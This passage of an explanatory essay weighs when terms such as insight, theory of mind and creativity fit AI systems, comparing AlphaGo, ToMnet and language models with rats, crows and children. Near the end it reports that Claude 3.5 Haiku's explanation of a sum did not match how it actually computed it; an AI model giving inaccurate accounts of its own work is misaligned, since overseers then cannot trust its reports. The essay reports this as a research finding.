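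In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs, and mathematicians in the field raised a similar concern, suggesting that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Checking the proofs cannot settle where the ideas came from, and a literature search cannot rule out unpublished sources. The companies would have to disclose the prompts, the model's working and the relevant training data so that others could see which ideas the model had been given.

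## When results like these justify psychological terms

Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance disproof, concluded that current models can have original ideas. Anyone can check whether the proof is original by comparing it with the literature, but "having ideas" describes what went on inside the model, and a correct proof doesn't show what that was. Psychologists who study animals have long faced this problem, because an animal can't explain how it solved a task and may have solved it in a way nobody expected.

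### Rats that smelled the paint

Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze, apparently by seeing subtle differences in the colour of the walls. This was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats turned out to be smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a personal communication in the early 1990s, so it illustrates the problem but is not strong evidence about rats.

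Psychologists call this unintended cue learning, and it is the animal counterpart of shortcut learning. The rats chose correctly, but it was a mistake to attribute their success to colour vision.

The psychologist Lloyd Morgan argued in 1903 that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one explains it adequately. Geirhos and colleagues adapt this rule, known as Morgan's Canon, to machine learning. They argue that nobody should credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. The rule works well for BERT's score on the argument test, which cue words explained completely. It gives less guidance when neither explanation is clearly the lower one. For example, a language model that adds by combining many partial rules is using a less familiar process than schoolbook carrying, but not a simpler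 one.

### Betty's hook

In 2002, researchers at Oxford offered a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty a straight wire and a hooked one for lifting a bucket of food out of a tube. After another crow took the hooked wire, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted the bucket. In a later experiment she did so in nine of ten valid trials, according to Scientific American's *Crafty Crow Rivals Primates in Toolmaking*.

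Betty had not handled wire before the study, so her hook looked like insight, which psychologists define as suddenly reaching a complete solution without trial and error. But Halina notes that Betty sometimes bent a tool and then tried to lift the food with the unbent end. An animal that understood what the hook was for would be unlikely to do that.

Researchers already knew that wild crows of this species make hooked tools from forked twigs. Bending seemed to be Betty's own invention until Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, reported that it is part of the species' natural behaviour. Ten of the 18 wild-caught crows they watched bent their stick tools. Betty also came from the wild, so she may have bent twigs before she saw a wire. Science News' *Betty the crow may not have invented her hook-bending tool trick* adds that the finding offers another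 explanation but doesn't disprove the original one.

A natural habit can still involve some invention. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* counts making an old type of tool from a new material as innovative, so a wire hook could qualify. A natural habit may also depend on learning. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* describes a more complex tool that some of these crows cut from pandanus leaves. Captive adults that were skilled with sticks but had never made this tool did not make it when given the leaves. Young crows need a year or longer to make it as well as adults do.

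### Controls for animals and for networks

Halina describes three precautions that researchers take before they credit an animal with insight. The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalent of each for a network.

| Precaution with animals | Explanation it rules out | Equivalent for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem the animal has not met, and allow few trials | Earlier trial and error | Check whether the training data contain the problem or its solution |
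| Choose a problem that natural behaviour would not solve | An inherited routine | Check what the designers built in |
| Probe what the animal grasps about the objects | A narrow rule that happens to work | Use cases in which the intended rule and a shortcut give different answers |

Researchers dispute how much built-in structure matters. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, as starting from a blank slate. In *Do submarines swim?*, Carchidi (2022) follows the psychologist Gary Marcus in objecting that the program came with a tree search, the rules of Go, knowledge of the board's symmetries, and layers that recognise a pattern wherever it appears.

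Buckner (2023) replies to this kind of objection in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. Nearly all influential philosophers who traced knowledge to experience accepted that a mind without any structure could learn nothing, so built-in structure does not show that learning was unimportant. The important question is whether that structure already contains the solution, as a habit of bending twigs might have contained Betty's hook. AlphaGo Zero discovered openings that its designers had not built in, although they had given it a way to search for good moves.

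### Words that carry a standard of evidence

Some psychological words cause little trouble in computing. "Memory" has a separate technical meaning, and "learning" is broad enough to cover both animals and machines. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) discuss words such as "perception", "awareness", "agency" and "theory of mind". They call these rich psychological terms, because cognitive scientists have argued for decades about what they mean and what evidence they require. They give three reasons to use these terms with care, though they don't want to ban them.

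Their main reason is that careless use of psychological terms makes it hard for researchers in different fields to understand one another. Scientists still disagree about when some of these terms apply to animals. If AI researchers use them by a looser standard, a claim about a network and a claim about a chimpanzee may look comparable when they are not. Access to a network's code does not settle whether a term applies, because trained networks are hard to interpret and psychologists disagree about the processes behind these abilities in people.

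Shevlin and Halina also point out that many rich psychological terms imply something about moral or intellectual status. A reader who learns that a system has "intrinsic motivation" may assume it has desires or even responsibilities. Such misunderstandings can lead to poorly designed laws, or to disappointment and funding cuts when the technology falls short of expectations.

Their most speculative reason is that familiar words can hide what is unusual about a machine. An image classifier may beat people on medical scans and still make errors no person would make, such as mistaking a toaster for an emu. A new word might describe this mix of strengths and weaknesses better than "perception". Psychologists have coined useful terms before, such as "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning".

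*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several later attempts to introduce new terms, including Yildirim and Paul's "instrumental knowledge", which means statistical connections that allow useful predictions. Critics replied that even this term credits language models with too much, because the models don't know anything in the human sense. A new term doesn't end the argument if it still contains a disputed word such as "knowledge".

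### Passing a false-belief test by predicting behaviour

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and goals to others. In a typical test, Anna puts chocolate in a box and leaves the room, and Ben then moves it to a drawer. A child who predicts that Anna will look in the box seems to know that Anna has a false belief. But the child could make the same prediction by using the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it.

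After Premack and Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, researchers designed tests to distinguish attributing mental states to others from following rules learned by watching them. In one kind of test, researchers give a chimpanzee an experience, then examine whether it uses its own experience to infer what a competitor can see. A rule learned from watching others is less useful in this test. By 2019, Shevlin and Halina saw a consensus emerging that chimpanzees attribute some mental states to others, although some researchers still disagreed.

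In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network called ToMnet to predict how simple agents would move around a grid. It learned only from examples of the agents' behaviour, yet it passed a false-belief test. Shevlin and Halina say that psychologists would describe this as reading behaviour rather than attributing mental states. They consider the result important because psychologists had suspected that reading behaviour might be enough to pass such a test, but could not demonstrate it with animals, whose full learning history nobody knows.

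ToMnet learned only from behaviour, but it may still represent more than behaviour. Freire and colleagues describe a network that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation changed the moves it predicted. ToMnet might likewise keep track of what each agent has seen. To find out, researchers would have to look for such a representation and check whether altering it changes ToMnet's predictions. The test alone shows that ToMnet can predict what agents will do, including agents that have missed a change, but not whether it has a theory of mind.

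### Anticipating an opponent

Language models often do well on stories about false beliefs but fail when researchers make simple changes to the stories. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues therefore had models and people play games (*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, 2026). In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Models and people played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that adapted to their choices.

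A simple player of this game repeats whatever has earned points. A more sophisticated player tracks how often the employer inspects. The most sophisticated player also considers how the employer will react to the player's choices, so after shirking several times, this player expects an inspection and works. Sohail and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of each strategy to people's choices, and the model of the most sophisticated strategy described those choices best.

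The table gives the models' average points per round. In the second condition, the prompt had the model predict the employer's choice before making its own.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 with the second prompt, did about as well as people. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 also adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and outperformed people. The researchers conclude that the models showed clear signs of mentalising, that is, of inferring others' beliefs and intentions and using them to make choices.

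Better prediction cannot explain all of these gains. Gemini earned far more with the second prompt even though its predictions were worse than chance, and DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so some models may have earned more just by switching.

The opponents were also algorithms, with no beliefs to infer. The results support saying that GPT-5 anticipates how an opponent will react and doesn't just repeat what worked before, but they don't show that it attributes beliefs to anyone. The human players' choices alone wouldn't show this about people either, though there is plenty of other evidence that people think about one another's beliefs.

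### AlphaGo by the standards for crows

Halina applies criteria from comparative psychology to AlphaGo. Psychologists often link insight to an ability to work through a series of actions mentally before trying them. For example, one raven was given food hanging from a long string. After a few pecks, it suddenly began to pull up a length of string, hold it underfoot and reach for more. It repeated this without error until it had the food. Some researchers explain such behaviour without appealing to insight.

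Insight also seems to require general knowledge of how things work. In a classic experiment, people have to attach a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. People find this hard because they think of the box only as a container, a habit called functional fixedness. Knowing that the box is rigid helps them see that it can be a shelf.

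Halina argues that AlphaGo has a counterpart to the first ability. Its tree search tries out continuations internally, without committing the program to playing them. The search can also explore moves that its training made unlikely, as it did with move 37. This fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of creatures that test hypotheses internally before they act.

AlphaGo lacks general knowledge and can play only on a 19 × 19 board under one set of rules. Tibetan Go, for instance, gives extra points to a player who holds all four corner points. A person who knows ordinary Go can usually adapt after hearing this rule, but AlphaGo can't play the variant successfully. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go, but it trained separately for each game and did not transfer what it learned from one to another.

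Halina thinks that AlphaGo's moves come from a process unlike animal insight, but that it still achieved what Boden calls transformational creativity by changing how people think about Go. She suggests that proverbs about the second line help people learn but can cause functional fixedness, which AlphaGo helps them overcome.

That transformation was in the players' thinking, and it is less clear that AlphaGo changed any of its own rules. The description suits AlphaGo, which learned human habits from expert games and then departed from them, better than AlphaGo Zero, which had no human conventions to break.

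The evidence supports saying that AlphaGo plans within standard Go, but not that it has insight in the sense psychologists use for crows. In later experiments, similar programs misjudged rings of stones even on the standard board, which suggests a further limit. A single language model can write stories, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games, a much wider range than AlphaGo's, but outsiders can rarely check whether its training data contained the solution.

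### Products, processes and agents

People can judge a proof or a story without knowing how its maker worked, which is a practical reason to judge creativity by the product. Many writers and scientists can't say where their best ideas came from, but people still call them creative.

Some philosophers argue that creativity depends on how something was made, because accidents can also produce original and valuable things. If someone trips over a pot of paint and the spill happens to make a beautiful and original picture, most people would call the person lucky rather than creative. Berys Gaut therefore argues that creativity involves agency, meaning that the maker's purposes, understanding and judgement must guide the work. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes also hold that a new and valuable thing is creative only if an agent is responsible for it.

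A valuable product can be an accident, which is a good reason not to judge creativity by a single product. That reason is weaker when a system repeatedly produces valuable results, because repeated success is unlikely to be luck. AlphaGo's moves were not accidents, because it selected them by comparing their expected results. Someone who still denies that AlphaGo was creative has to explain what agency adds to reliable selection.

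Gaut would answer that the maker has to understand and evaluate what it is doing. But an impression of purpose is poor evidence that it does. Freire and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which people watched simple shapes move on a screen and described pursuit, conflict and escape. Dennett notes that it is often practical to say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen, because this helps to predict its next move. As Freire and colleagues read Dennett, speaking this way implies nothing about what the program is really like.

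They find no strong evidence that current AI systems have the forms of agency people attribute to them, and suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives. A model that someone has told to settle a conjecture fits that description. This might be enough for a weak version of the agency requirement, but not for one that requires the model to have its own purposes.

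Ideas about who deserves the credit have also changed. Bozenhard, in *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, points out that the *Odyssey* opens by asking the Muse to sing, and that Plato thought poets could compose well only what a Muse impelled them to. Greek audiences admired the poems but did not regard the poet as their creator. Someone could similarly admire a model's proof but credit the mathematicians whose papers it learned from. Whether that is fair depends on how much the model added, which may not be clear from the proof alone. It is therefore clearer to speak of a "creative product" when only the product has been examined, and of a "creative agent" only when there is evidence about the process.

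### Separating ability from test results

In linguistics, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Tired people make grammatical mistakes without forgetting the grammar. The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argues that fair comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction and have to account for the different limits on each. For example, people can't react to changes in an image that are too small for them to see, so their lack of reaction doesn't show that human vision follows a better rule than a machine does.

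A test can therefore underestimate an ability, as when o3 misread pictures of puzzles, or suggest one that is missing, as with the rats. Freire and colleagues describe the same difficulty in tests of moral judgement, where a sensible answer may come from reasoning about the problem or from patterns in the training text.

The distinction between competence and performance becomes an excuse if people can blame every failure on performance. Anyone who claims that an obstacle hides an ability should therefore show that the score rises when the obstacle is removed, as GPT-4's did on letter puzzles when it could run code. Anyone who attributes a success to a cue should likewise show that the score falls without the cue, as BERT's did when it dropped to chance.

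### Idealised people and unfamiliar strategies

Researchers comparing machines with humans can also misjudge the humans. Buckner proposes a contest between AI systems with built-in abstract knowledge and systems that learn it from experience, to see which are more successful or more human-like. "Human-like" has to refer to what people actually do, which researchers often overestimate. In earlier work, he gave the name "anthropofabulation" to this bias of comparing animals or machines with an exaggerated picture of human ability.

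*Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports that children up to the age of five failed to make the wire hook in Betty's task, and that most did not succeed until they were eight. A crow that fails the task has done no worse than most five-year-olds. People also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a student who memorises a chapter about Hannibal and gets a better mark in a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who understands the history.

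Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two related errors in research on language models. One is to treat a failure as proof that the model lacks an ability, without considering what else could have caused it. The other is to dismiss a successful strategy because people don't use it. In arithmetic, for example, a model that never carries the 1 may still be adding.

An unfamiliar method should be called an ability if it works across the range of cases that the ability's name implies. Recognising cows by the grass around them fails this standard, whether a network or a person does it, because it doesn't work for cows that aren't on grass.

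### A double standard about human minds

Carchidi sees the opposite danger, that people make machines seem too human. He follows Chomsky in arguing that people study the mind by standards they would never apply to the body. Nobody says that a child learns to have an immune system, but many insist that children acquire language only by learning. Carchidi thinks this double standard leads people to underestimate what is distinctive about human minds and then to see themselves in AlphaGo. He admits that his analysis gives only a general indication of this.

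Carchidi's example of what people overlook is everyday language use. Speakers can produce an unlimited range of sentences that suit their situation without being determined by it. For example, someone standing among elephants can talk about a poem set in New York. AlphaGo's moves suit the game, but it can only play Go, and only on a fixed board, whereas people could play with pebbles on a grid they had drawn themselves. Carchidi therefore denies that AlphaGo strategises at all.

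The contrast between AlphaGo and human speech is convincing, but it does not clearly show that AlphaGo doesn't strategise, because a program can strategise within one game without having the freedom of human speech. Carchidi also quotes Chomsky's remark that arguing over such words is like debating whether submarines swim. If the question is only about words, we learn no more about the program by denying that it strategises than by affirming it.

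Language models are a harder case for this view because their sentences are varied and usually suit the context. A model computes probabilities from its input and then often picks words partly at random, whereas human speech is supposed to be neither determined nor random. But Carchidi says science can describe this freedom and probably cannot explain it. No experiment has shown that human speech has a kind of freedom that a model's output could be proved to lack, so critics who use this freedom as a test for machines are only assuming that people pass it.

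### Minds or cultural technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argued in 2025 that large AI models are best understood as cultural and social technologies that, like writing, print and libraries, let people use what others have written and discovered. On this view, asking whether a language model has insight is a little like asking whether a library does.

An older thought experiment by Bender and Koller supports part of this view. As Freire and colleagues retell it, a very intelligent octopus intercepts messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of the pair. It can keep up a friendly chat but fails when a good reply depends on connecting the words to circumstances it can't observe. Bender and Koller conclude that exposure to text alone does not give access to meaning.

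The Othello network is a reason for caution about this argument, because it built a usable model of a board from sequences of moves alone. The argument also applies less directly to current systems that take in images and run code. But even a model that represents the world well could be a technology for passing on culture, just as a library with accurate maps is.

New results don't settle whether a model is only a "cultural technology", like a library. No library contained the unit distance disproof, but tools such as telescopes also reveal things that nobody knew. The comparison with a library is weaker when a model selects and combines the steps of a long argument, because library readers do that work themselves. The term "cultural technology" describes where much of a model's material comes from and how people use the model, but only experiments on the model can show what it does with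 that material.

### Three networks and the words that fit them

The success of the patch-mosaic formula supports saying that Kamb and Ganguli's small image generators "recombine", but not that they "imagine". AI researchers have used "imagination" for systems that simulate results before they act, and AlphaGo's search arguably fits that limited sense. The patch-mosaic formula has no step that compares alternatives or checks the whole image.

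Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 using partial rules, one of which also worked outside ordinary sums, so "calculates" fits better than "remembers". Saying that the model "understands addition" would suggest that it has a method that extends to numbers of any length, and a correct answer to one short sum is not evidence of that. The model's explanation of its answer did not match its calculation, so "introspects" does not fit.

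The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture solved an open problem, so "original" fits its result. It is much less certain that the model showed "insight" in the sense used for crows, because outsiders can't inspect its training data. The model also searched at length for a counterexample rather than suddenly arriving at a complete solution, but this is hardly a criticism, since many human proofs don't come suddenly either.

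Researchers would need evidence from altered problems to justify the term "understanding". They could plant an error in the proof and see whether the model finds it, or change an assumption and ask the model which steps still hold. Shankar's phrase is justified if he meant an original idea that readers can find in a proof, but not if he meant a conscious thought, because the proof isn't evidence of one.
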